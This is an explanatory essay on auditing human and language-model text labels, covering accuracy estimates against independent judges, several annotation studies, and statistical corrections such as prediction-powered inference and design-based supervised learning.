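To find out whether human labels or model labels are better, a researcher has to check both against something else, such as a public record, a written rule or a more careful judge. A gap between a classifier's scores on the two sets of labels can't show which set is better.

### Why the third judge has to be independent

Suppose a person and a language model each label comments "hostile" or "not hostile", and they agree on 74%. If every comment has a right label and the person's errors are unrelated to the model's, the person could be right 80% of the time and the model 90%, or the other way round. The person could also be right every time and the model 74% of the time.

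To see why, let p be an annotator's accuracy, assumed to be the same for both labels, and let q = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one who guesses. Two annotators then agree on a share of comments equal to

(1 + q₁ × q₂) / 2

A single agreement rate gives only the product of the two unknown numbers, here 0.48.

A third judge supplies two more agreement rates, which is enough to work out all three accuracies. Say that the judge agrees with the person on 77% of comments and with the model on 86%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48 for the person and the model, 0.54 for the person and the judge, and 0.72 for the model and the judge. The model's q is then

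√(0.48 × 0.72 / 0.54) = 0.8

so its accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for the person and 95% for the judge.

The calculation fails if the judge's errors are related to either annotator's errors. Suppose the judge is another language model that makes the same mistakes as the first. It would agree with the first model on every comment and with the person on 74%. The calculation would put the model's accuracy at 100% and the person's at 74%, although the true figures are 90% and 80%. If the judge were a supervisor who trained the human annotators, the calculation could favour the person in the same way. Complete independence is rare because people and models tend to mislabel the same texts.

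An early audit, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), used language models to choose which published labels to recheck. It covered four datasets whose labels record whether a text is factually consistent with a source document. The researchers combined the answers of four models, including GPT-4, on 160 texts from each dataset. Two of the paper's authors then relabelled every text on which the combined answer differed from the published label, without seeing either answer. They found errors in 6.2% to 21.2% of the published labels, depending on the dataset. These figures imply that they agreed with the models on 84 of the 182 disputed texts, slightly less than half.

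If the models and the original annotators had made the same mistake, nobody reviewed the label, so it stayed in the gold set and the models' answer counted as correct. Every correction also changed a label to the models' answer. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% on the old labels to 83% on the new ones, while a small classifier trained on data from the same benchmarks fell from 76% to 73%. Much of GPT-4's gain may be real, since the two authors judged the disputed texts blind. The models are now old, so the study's more lasting finding is that published human labels can contain many errors.

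### What would make a label correct

An audit also needs a definition of "correct". The correct label for a comment such as "The mayor is a clown", on a town's web forum, depends on what the label is supposed to record.

A politician's party can be checked against the party's membership list, so researchers can score labels from people and models without deciding which source deserves more trust. The check also catches errors that a person and a model share. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Törnberg in which annotators guessed a politician's party from a single tweet. GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 86.0% for a majority vote of expert coders. GPT-4 may have seen some of the tweets before, which would make its score a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

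A moderator might instead ask whether the comment breaks a forum rule against attacking other members. The correct label then follows from a careful reading of the rule. If the mayor isn't a member, the comment is allowed, even if every annotator marks it as a violation. Their agreement might be a good reason to change the rule, but the correct label depends on the current one. If the mayor used to be a member and the rule doesn't mention former members, there is no correct label until the forum's owners decide whether the rule covers them.

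The mayor's office might ask how many residents would find the comment insulting. This label describes people's reactions, so the standard is by definition a sample of the city's residents. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen residents feel insulted, a model that predicted 20% made a bad prediction. That holds even if the residents misjudged the comment, because the model was supposed to predict their reactions.

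Human labels can still be wrong about residents' reactions. Students in another country are the wrong sample, and people who click at random don't report a reaction. The margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 residents and more than forty with five. A majority vote also hides how divided the residents are.

Many datasets don't specify which of these targets their labels measure. In a codebook, "offensive" could mean that a comment breaks a policy or that it offends readers, so an auditor could judge the same label correct under one meaning and wrong under the other.

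### Marking errors in weather reports

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of error rates. Annotators marked passages and gave each a category, such as "contradictory" or "misleading". One task was to find errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from tables of data. Much of this task was checking facts, since the annotators could compare each statement with the table. Six language models marked these texts, as did crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. In another task, the models looked for 18 propaganda techniques in news articles.

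Seven of the authors then judged a sample of 216 marks, 18 from each model on each of the two tasks, without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% correct. They later judged 108 marks by crowd workers the same way and rated 45.3% correct. In another 17 of the 108, the worker had found a real problem but chosen the wrong category, a common mistake among the models too.

The four-point difference doesn't show that the models were better. The uncertainty from sampling alone is about seven points for the models and nine for the workers. The models' figure also includes the propaganda task, which was harder for them, while the workers' figure covers only the data task. Only one judge checked each mark, and the sample has equal numbers from each category, so rare kinds of error count as much as common ones. The judges looked only at marked passages, so the audit measures precision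 and leaves out the errors that an annotator missed.

For anyone who uses human labels as gold, a more important result is that the model marks the authors judged correct overlapped with the workers' marks by only 24%, or 51% if the category didn't have to match. A researcher who scored the models against the workers' labels would have counted many correct marks as errors.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were correct on 56.4% of their marks, which puts the other three models at about 43%. All six date from early 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. Some of the six models' mistakes came from too much attention to small details, such as marking a rounded number as misleading. Others were misreadings, such as a claim that wind speed data were missing when the table contained them.

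### Criticism of town councils in Spanish news

Bermejo and colleagues tested four models and 146 university students on 210 Spanish news articles about a programme to pay off local governments' debts. The annotators listed the municipalities in each article, counted them, said whether the article criticised the municipal government, and identified who made the criticism and whom it targeted. Some answers required outside knowledge, such as whether a councillor named without a party belonged to the opposition.

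The researchers made the gold labels themselves. One author answered all the questions for all 210 articles. A second author or a research assistant then answered the same questions, and other authors settled any differences. The two sets of answers matched on 82% to 91% of articles, depending on the question.

Each student read three articles for course credit and had to pass attention checks. All four models scored higher than the students on every question, although for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, the difference was not statistically significant on the question of who made the criticism. On the three questions with the same guidelines for all annotators, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the gold labels at least 70% of the time, a common threshold for acceptable agreement, but the students did not.

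Effort probably explains part of the gap. The median student spent about six minutes on each article, and two students who read the same article gave the same answer about criticism only 58% of the time. But the three newer models also did better than the top half of the students, chosen by their scores on these same articles. Choosing them this way overstates their accuracy, since some of them had easy articles or made lucky guesses.

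The result is fairly strong evidence that models can beat educated but hurried readers on questions that mostly have definite answers. It is weaker evidence that they can beat students who have more time and a search engine. The researchers also looked for a political pattern in the models' mistakes and found none, though they call this check preliminary.

### One linguist's judgement

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) used a single person as the standard. Twenty-four linguistics students learned to classify sentences from TED talks by the kind of evaluation each one expresses. "Affect" covers the speaker's feelings, "Judgement" covers people and their behaviour, and "Appreciation" covers things. The categories are easy to confuse. One student labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as Appreciation and another as Judgement. Under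 the written rule it is Appreciation, because the sentence evaluates a period of time rather than people.

A senior linguist labelled 440 sentences as the gold standard. The table gives average agreement with the linguist's labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The first column shows agreement on whether a sentence is evaluative at all.

| Annotators compared with the linguist | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
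|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models did better than the students on all three categories and about as well on whether a sentence was evaluative. The rows aren't quite comparable, because each of the students' figures covers three annotators (the linguist and two students) and so includes disagreements between the students. A rough adjustment using the students' agreement with one another gives about 0.26, 0.15 and 0.28 for the three categories, which is still below every model's figure.

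The models had another advantage because the researchers tried three prompts and kept the one whose labels best matched the linguist's on a separate sample. The students practised for a semester, but they didn't discuss their disagreements after labelling, and none was a native speaker of English.

A larger problem is that nobody knows how often a second senior linguist would have agreed with the first. The models would be close to expert level if two experts reached an alpha of only 0.4, but far from it if the experts reached 0.8. Imamovic and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence may have several plausible answers, and they consider neither the students' labels nor the models' reliable enough to train a classifier.

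The models gave the same label as the linguist to 84% to 90% of the sentences the linguist had labelled Affect, but to only 16% to 22% of those labelled Judgement, many of which they labelled Affect. A classifier trained on the models' labels could learn to treat moral criticism as an expression of feeling, even though the models agreed with the linguist more than the students did.

### Who follows a 300-line rulebook?

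*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) argues that language models follow detailed safety definitions more closely than people do. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco AI Defense, which uses such definitions in content moderation. They wrote a long document, called a constitution, for each category of harm. The one for harassment has over 300 lines of criteria, exceptions and worked examples.

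People and models used the same documents to label 392 requests from HarmBench, a set of prompts for testing AI safety. The study measured how often three people, or three models from different companies, did not all agree on whether the user intended harm.

| Category | Three people not unanimous | Three models not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
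| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The difference on harassment is about two requests. The difference on non-violent crime is large, but the rule on piracy could account for most of it. HarmBench contains about 100 requests like "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" The document lists piracy as a crime, yet three of the four annotators didn't mark these requests. A short reminder about piracy might have removed much of the disagreement.

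A unanimous label can still depart from the document, so Berlin and Swanda checked faithfulness themselves in the 91 cases where the majority label from people differed from the majority label from models. They concluded that people often chose the single best category instead of judging each one separately, and marked texts that sounded harmful without applying the exceptions. For example, two of four annotators marked a request for a bomb threat as harassment, although the document requires an identifiable victim.

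The examples are convincing, but the paper describes no outside judge, and readers can't check the verdicts because the company has not released the documents. The documents may also suit models better than people. An AI system drafts changes to them, and the authors find gaps by looking for texts on which models disagree. The authors did not use HarmBench in those revisions, but years of testing on people might have produced a shorter document that people follow better. The models also judged one category at a time, and people might have made fewer of the first kind of mistake if they had done the same.

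Long definitions don't settle every case either. On real chatbot conversations, three leading models still disagreed 191 times, and in most of the cases checked, each model cited a different passage of the same document. A person could resolve these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the document doesn't specify. Neither label is an error in these cases, because the rule doesn't determine which label is correct.

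### Propaganda and negated findings

On the propaganda task, models did worse than people. Kasner and colleagues measured agreement with gamma, which extends Krippendorff's alpha to marked passages. The experts who created the dataset had reached 0.31 with one another before they discussed their differences. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 0.16 with the experts' final labels. The dataset had been public since 2019, so the model might have seen it in training, but that would have raised its score. This was a harder test for models than a comparison with crowd workers, because the task had 18 categories and the annotators were trained experts.

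Programs that label medical text can mistake a condition that a report rules out for one the patient has. If a radiology report says "No evidence of aortic dissection" (a tear in the body's main artery), a program that reacts to the name will label the patient as having the condition. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* describes this as a continuing problem for language-processing systems and cites a finding that up to 40% of highlighted terms can be false alarms. The paper says large language models have a strong grasp of meaning and considers using them to label training data for smaller programs. It doesn't blame them in particular for the problem.

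An audit of any such labels should still test negated findings separately, because overall accuracy can hide errors in a small group of texts, as it did with the TikTok comments about border control. Auditors also have to decide whether to check that the label matches the report or that the report was right about the patient. A radiologist can check the first by comparing the label with the report, but only a later scan or operation can settle the second.

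### Should human labels be the standard?

One argument for human labels is that words like "hostile" get their meaning from the people who use them, and that a classifier's decisions affect people. Another is that human labels come from outside the systems under test, which avoids the circularity of a search engine sorting its results with the same model that grades them.

Critics can reply that the people who label datasets often have no special claim to this authority. A crowd worker who overlooks a wrong temperature in a weather report isn't defining what "contradictory" means, and a student who doesn't recognise a councillor isn't expressing a Spanish reader's point of view. When a record establishes the facts or a document sets the rules, a human label is only an attempt to match it. The argument from independence is stronger, but it supports using any source unrelated to the model under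 test, not just people. It has also weakened, since some crowd workers now get their answers from chatbots.

The main argument against human labels is that they are inconsistent. Essential AI used this argument to justify model labels as a reference in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a collection of 23.6 billion web pages sorted by subject, type and quality. Six people, in two groups of three, labelled 1,150 pages in four of its categories. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between two people, and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and either of two language models. Although these ranges overlap, every person agreed more with both models than with any other person.

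Random human errors could explain this pattern, as with the students in the political science tasks. That is a reasonable argument against using a single person's labels as gold, but it doesn't show that the models were right. The two models had a kappa of 0.81 with each other, which could come from accuracy or from shared tendencies.

Defenders of human labels can reply more convincingly that people decided what was correct in all of these audits. Kasner and colleagues judged the marked passages, Bermejo and colleagues settled the answers about Spanish politics, a linguist labelled the TED talks, and Berlin and Swanda interpreted their own rules. The audits therefore show that hurried or inexperienced annotators often fall short of careful ones, and that models sometimes come closer, but they don't show that models should overrule careful people.

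If careful judges earn their authority through time, knowledge and access to evidence, a model might earn it the same way. This seems right for facts. When a person and a model disagree about a councillor's party, the answer can be checked in election records, and a model that matches those records more often than the person does is the better annotator. The argument also holds for rules, as far as the rule is clear. It fails for reactions, because a model with unlimited time and knowledge would still only be predicting what people feel. Statistical corrections that take human labels as their target therefore make good sense for reactions, but for facts and rules they need labels from people who have checked carefully.

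People also have to decide what a rule should say. The first version of Berlin and Swanda's harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. Labels based on it missed 26 cases of harassment in the human labels, 23 of them marked by all four annotators. Most of the 26 were requests to invent damaging stories about named politicians. A model that left those requests unmarked would have been following the document correctly, so the annotators' labels were evidence that the document was too narrow. In later versions, F1 against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.65.

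## Effects on research findings, and statistical corrections

Researchers often label texts to compare groups of them. For example, a political scientist may want to know whether comments about football are more hostile than comments about politics. Even rare label errors can lead to the wrong answer if they are more common in one group than in the other.

### Errors that follow the variable under study

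Suppose 20% of political comments and 20% of football comments are hostile, and a language model labels 10,000 of each. Its only error is to mark 5% of the harmless football comments as hostile, perhaps because of phrases like "we'll destroy them". The labels then show hostility in 24% of football comments and 20% of political ones, even though the model's overall accuracy is 98%. This false difference of four percentage points has a standard error of only 0.6 points, so it would be highly statistically significant. Labelling more comments would reduce the standard error without removing the false difference.

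Errors that are equally common in both groups do less harm. If a model marks a share s of hostile comments and a share f of harmless ones as hostile, it turns the true difference between the groups into

(s − f) × true difference

If the true rates of hostile comments are 20% and 30%, and the model catches 90% of hostile comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the measured rates are 26% and 34%. The difference shrinks from ten points to eight but keeps its direction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also distinguishes errors that mainly shrink an effect from correlated errors that lead to a wrong estimate however much data there is.

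Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had labelled 789 of the interviews. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, was 91% accurate against their labels, but its errors depended on who was speaking. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than hosts did, and the child's sex made no significant difference. In ChatGPT's labels, the difference between refugees and hosts disappeared, and parents seemed to have significantly lower ambitions for sons. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but high accuracy alone can't rule them out. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, ran a simulation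 in which labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### How often conclusions change

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and collected 13 million labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

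For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on reference labels and one on a model's labels, and checked whether each showed a significant difference at the 5% level. They counted the model-based conclusion as wrong if it was a false positive (a significant difference that the reference labels did not show), a missed effect, or a significant difference in the opposite direction. Their overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

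risk = (false positive rate + missed effect rate + reversal rate) / 2

| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Reversals | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Random labels miss nearly every real difference but rarely produce a false one. GPT-4o's false positive rate was three times that of random labels, which suggests that many of its errors follow a pattern. On several tasks, model labels also led to more wrong conclusions than artificial labels with the same F1 but randomly placed errors. All 18 models are now old, and the best current ones may do better. But the larger models in the table did better than the smaller ones mainly by missing fewer effects, and their false positive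 rate was hardly lower.

Baumann and colleagues used objective facts as the reference labels for some tasks. For the rest, they used labels from experts or crowd workers, removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, and treated the remaining labels as free of error. They acknowledge that this could make the true risk higher or lower than their estimate. Many of the datasets had only one annotator per text, so there were no disagreements to remove. They also compared the models with random labels and random conclusions, but not with a second team of people. Two human teams would sometimes reach different conclusions too, especially when a result is close to the significance threshold, where the models' false positive rate approached 70%. The 31% is therefore a rate of disagreement with one set of human labels, and only part of it may be due to model errors.

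High accuracy gave limited protection against this risk, which was still 50% on one task where the labels had an F1 of 93%. Baumann and colleagues also found no link between the risk and how well the human annotators agreed. That finding is weak because they measured agreement after removing the disputed texts, so most of the tasks with a known alpha had an alpha of exactly 1. This left little variation to analyse.

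The study's title refers to "p-hacking", in which a researcher tries different analyses until one is statistically significant. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. With only the seven best models, this still happened for 70%. Researchers can guard against this by registering the model and prompt before they see any results.

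### Subtracting the model's average error

A researcher can also keep the model's labels and correct the final estimate. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a method that makes no assumptions about how the model errs. The model labels a large set of texts, and both the model and people label a separate random sample. In that sample, the model's average minus people's average estimates the model's average error, which they call the "rectifier". Subtracting the rectifier from the model's average on the large set gives the corrected estimate.

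In an invented example, a model marks 30% of 10,000 comments as hostile. A random sample of 500 others gives these results:

| | Model: hostile | Model: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: hostile | 95 | 15 | 110 |
| People: not hostile | 60 | 330 | 390 |
| Total | 155 | 345 | 500 |

The model marked 31% of the sample as hostile and people marked 22%, so the rectifier is 9 points and the corrected estimate is 30 − 9 = 21%.

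The standard error combines the uncertainty from both sets:

√(variance of model label minus human label / 500 + variance of model labels / 10,000)

A label is 1 for hostile and 0 for not hostile. The model's label minus the human label is 1 for the 60 comments that only the model marked hostile, −1 for the 15 that only people marked hostile, and 0 for the rest. The variance of this difference is 75/500 − 0.09² = 0.142. The variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The standard error is then √(0.142/500 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.0175, or just under 1.75 points.

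The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 22% with a standard error of 1.85 points. With the correction, the model's 10,000 labels add only about as much precision as 60 more human labels would. Without it, the estimate would be 30% with a standard error of 0.5 points, which is precise but far from the 22% that the human labels give.

### Why the gain is small and when it grows

The gain is small because the researcher has to estimate the model's error from only 500 comments, and that error varies almost as much from comment to comment as the human labels do (variances of 0.142 and 0.172). Even if the model labeled a million comments, the standard error would fall only from 1.75 to 1.68 points.

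The gain is larger when the model and people disagree on fewer comments. If the model marked 20 comments that people did not, and people marked 5 that the model did not, the standard error would fall to about 1.1 points. Reaching the same standard error with human labels alone would take nearly 1,500 labels.

For a rare label, the correction may make an estimate less precise even when agreement is high. In the table near the start, a person and a model agreed on 94 of 100 comments, but the person marked only 4% as hostile. With a sample of 500 comments in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.9 points for human labels alone and 1.1 points for the corrected estimate.

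A variance formula in Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, shows when this happens. If the model labels far more texts than people do, the correction helps only when

variance of model labels < 2 × covariance of model and human labels

For yes-or-no labels, this means that the share of model-marked comments that people also mark, minus the share of the other comments that people mark, has to exceed one half. The difference is 95/155 − 15/345 = 0.57 in the 500-comment sample, which is barely enough, and 2/6 − 2/94 = 0.31 in the earlier table, which is too low.

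The plain correction gives the model's labels full weight, although people agree with only 61% of its hostile labels. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the model's labels by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 0 leaves out the model's labels, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The best weight in the example is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 21.5% with a standard error of 1.5 points. At that weight, the model's labels are worth about 300 human labels, compared with 60 under the plain correction.

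In theory, the weighted estimate is essentially never worse than one based on human labels alone. But *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that the gains are often small or negligible in practice. It also notes that a model may predict well for some kinds of text and badly for others.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs. They reduce to the ordinary formulas when the model's labels carry no information. In the example, a standard error of one point would take about 1,700 human labels alone, or 1,100 with the weighted correction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts, but precision depends mainly on the number of human labels, not their share. In a collection of 1,000 comments, 5% is 50 labels,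 which would give a standard error of about six points if used alone.

### Corrected labels for a regression

Egami and colleagues developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for studies that relate labels to other variables, such as a commenter's age or party. The researcher first sets the probability that each text will go to a human annotator, then selects texts at random with those probabilities. The researcher then trains a small predictor of the human label from the model's label and other known facts about the text. In the example, it would predict 0.61 for comments the model marked hostile and 0.04 for the others. To avoid overfitting, the researcher trains the predictor for each part of the data only on the other parts.

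Each text then gets a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the prediction, Y is the human label, and π is the probability that the text is selected for human labelling. R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not. The researcher replaces the original labels with these corrected ones in the regression.

Suppose every comment has a 5% chance of being checked by a person, and the model marks one as hostile. If nobody checks it, its corrected label is 0.61. If a person checks it and agrees, the label is 0.61 + 0.39/0.05 = 8.4, and if the person disagrees, it is 0.61 − 0.61/0.05 = −11.6. These values make no sense for a single comment, but each checked comment represents twenty, and the values average out correctly over many comments. A poor predictor makes the result less precise but does not bias it. In the football example, human checks would reveal the model's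 extra errors on football, and the false difference would disappear on average.

Comments can have different probabilities of being checked by people. A researcher could have people label half of the comments about border control and 2% of the rest, as long as the researcher records the probabilities and none is zero. Checking only comments that the model is unsure about would give the others a probability of zero and leave the model's confident errors uncorrected. A sample chosen for convenience, such as the first 500 comments in a file, has a similar problem because the model's error rate there may differ from its error rate elsewhere.

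The human labels used for the correction must also be new to the model. Song and colleagues call reusing training data "double-dipping" and show with data on house prices that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. A researcher who rewrites a prompt until the model matches 500 human labels and then uses the same 500 for the correction makes a similar mistake. A model that has memorised published labels would cause the same problem.

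### How the corrections perform

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets and found low bias and reliable confidence intervals. Baumann and colleagues reported less encouraging results from a comparison of 21 remedies, which combined different ways of choosing texts for people to label, using those labels and selecting a model.

Adding human labels to the model's without a correction left the false positive rate at 30% or more. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate was about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, a correction that sends people the texts on which the model is most likely to be wrong, lowered the false positive rate to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives considerably. But the corrected analyses missed real effects more often than the uncorrected mixture, by up to 60 percentage points. Using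 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

The corrections miss more effects mostly because they account for the uncertainty in the estimates. In the 10,000-comment example, the correction raises the standard error from 0.5 points to 1.75, so a researcher would detect fewer differences, real or false. Human labels alone also did better than the corrections, which is more surprising because a well-chosen weight should prevent this. Part of the reason may be that the 1,000 human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, which left few other texts for the model to add information about. The result is therefore weak evidence about a project with 1,000 human labels and a million texts.

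Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, give the probability of each category for a text. They then tested whether using those probabilities works better than using only the most likely category. The table gives the typical error of their regression coefficients in percentage points, averaged over the three models. Errors are measured against the result from the full set of human labels, and each correction used only 300 labelled comments or 450 labelled protest events.

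| Method | Hate speech: likeliest category | Hate speech: probabilities | Protests: likeliest category | Protests: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only, uncorrected | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| Plain correction | 5.97 | 5.41 | 5.32 | 4.44 |
| Correction with a trained predictor | 4.83 | 4.75 | 4.31 | 4.17 |
| Human labels only | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.19 | 5.19 |

Using only the most likely category, the plain correction did worse than human labels alone for all three models on both datasets. The correction with a trained predictor, as in design-based supervised learning, did better than human labels alone. Using probabilities helped the plain correction most, likely because a label of "70% hate speech" already includes some of the uncertainty that a weight or predictor would otherwise have to add. With the trained predictor, probabilities reduced the error by only 0.6% to 4.1%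 across three datasets, which in some tests was equivalent to needing about a tenth fewer human labels. Keeping the probabilities takes no extra human work, so it is worthwhile even for a small gain.

The uncorrected labels had the smallest average error in the table. The models' bias on these datasets was smaller than the random error from having so few human labels. On the third dataset, news sentences, Qwen's labels did worse uncorrected than when corrected with a trained predictor. A researcher can't know which case applies without human labels, and ordinary confidence intervals for uncorrected estimates don't account for the bias. Uncorrected labels from a good model may be the better choice when a rough estimate is enough, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a small difference is real.

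### Audits that may stop early

The methods above assume that the researcher fixes the number of human labels in advance. If the researcher instead checks the result after every batch and stops once the interval is narrow enough, each check adds another chance that an ordinary interval will miss the true value.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops confidence intervals that stay valid no matter when the researcher stops collecting labels. As each text arrives, the method sends it to a person with a probability that is always above zero and depends on how uncertain the human label seems. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

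Being able to stop early requires more human labels. A researcher who fixed the sample size in advance could get an ordinary 95% interval of the same width from at most 385 randomly chosen human labels, without using a model. The early-stopping method makes most sense when texts arrive continuously and someone has to monitor the results.

### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections estimate how the human annotators would have labeled the whole collection. In the 10,000-comment example, the 21% is the estimated share of comments that those annotators, using that codebook, would have marked as hostile. If they overlook sarcasm, the corrected estimate will contain the same error. The model may have been right about some of the 60 comments that only it marked, but the correction treats all 60 as errors. Whether human labels are the right target depends on what the label is meant to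 record.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extended the method to projects in which an expert reviews some of the human labels. The model labels every text, two people label a random sample, and an expert rules on a random part of that sample. The corrected label becomes

g + (R/π) × (m − g) + (RV/πρ) × (A − m)

A is the expert's ruling, and m is a prediction of that ruling from the human labels and everything else known about the text. V is 1 if the expert reviewed the text, and ρ is the probability of that review. The middle term uses people's labels to correct the model, and the last term uses the expert's rulings to correct people's labels.

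In simulations with 50,000 texts, the ordinary method treated a majority vote of the two people as correct, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. Voting didn't help because both people tended to make mistakes on the same hard texts. The extended method's intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. When the human labels were good, its typical error was 17% lower than that of a correction using only the expert's rulings. In a more realistic setting, it was 10% lower. When the human labels were poor and expert rulings scarce, the extended method had almost no advantage.

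Chew and Williams found a similar pattern in about 116,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, though their "expert" was a separate panel of crowd workers. Any bias in the expert's rulings carries over to the method's results. The expert must also review some texts on which the two people agree, because otherwise their shared errors go undetected.

### Bounds for ambiguous texts

The corrections also assume that every text has one right label. Nakamura and colleagues, who found that models and people often disagree about the same texts, propose a method for texts that have no single right label under the codebook. A researcher calculates the result twice, first counting every ambiguous text as negative and then counting every one as positive. If θ is the share of positive texts, then

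(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ ≤ θ ≤ (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ + Aᵢ]

where N is the number of texts, Ŷᵢ the label of text i from a person or a model, and Aᵢ is 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 if not. If 18% of comments are clearly hostile and 8% are ambiguous, the share of hostile comments is between 18% and 26%.

Nobody can check every text for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues estimate it from disagreement among several models. A researcher then judges a random subset directly and corrects the estimate:

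Ãᵢ = Âᵢ + (Sᵢ / Pr(Sᵢ = 1)) × (Aᵢ − Âᵢ)

Here Âᵢ is the models' estimate, Sᵢ is 1 if the researcher checked the text, and Ãᵢ replaces Aᵢ in the bounds. This is the same correction as in design-based supervised learning, applied to ambiguity instead of hostility. Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible. Calling too many texts ambiguous only widens the bounds, while calling too few ambiguous can make them too narrow to include the right answer.

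The distance between the bounds equals the share of ambiguous texts, so the bounds are of little use when ambiguity is common. In the 14 political science tasks, the agreement rates imply that the three students split on 18% of texts about fiscal policy and 70% of texts about emotive rhetoric. If all those texts were ambiguous, the bounds on emotive rhetoric would be 70 points apart. Bounds on a difference between two groups are wider still, because the two groups' ambiguous shares are added together. If 8% of football comments and 8% of political comments were ambiguous, the bounds on the difference would be 16 points apart. These bounds include the case where every ambiguous football comment is hostile and every ambiguous political one is harmless, which is unlikely if the same codebook applies to both.

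The basic version of the bounds also assumes that labels on clear texts are right. A football fan's "we'll destroy them" is clearly harmless, so a model that marks it as hostile would still create a false difference between football and politics unless the researcher also corrected the labels.
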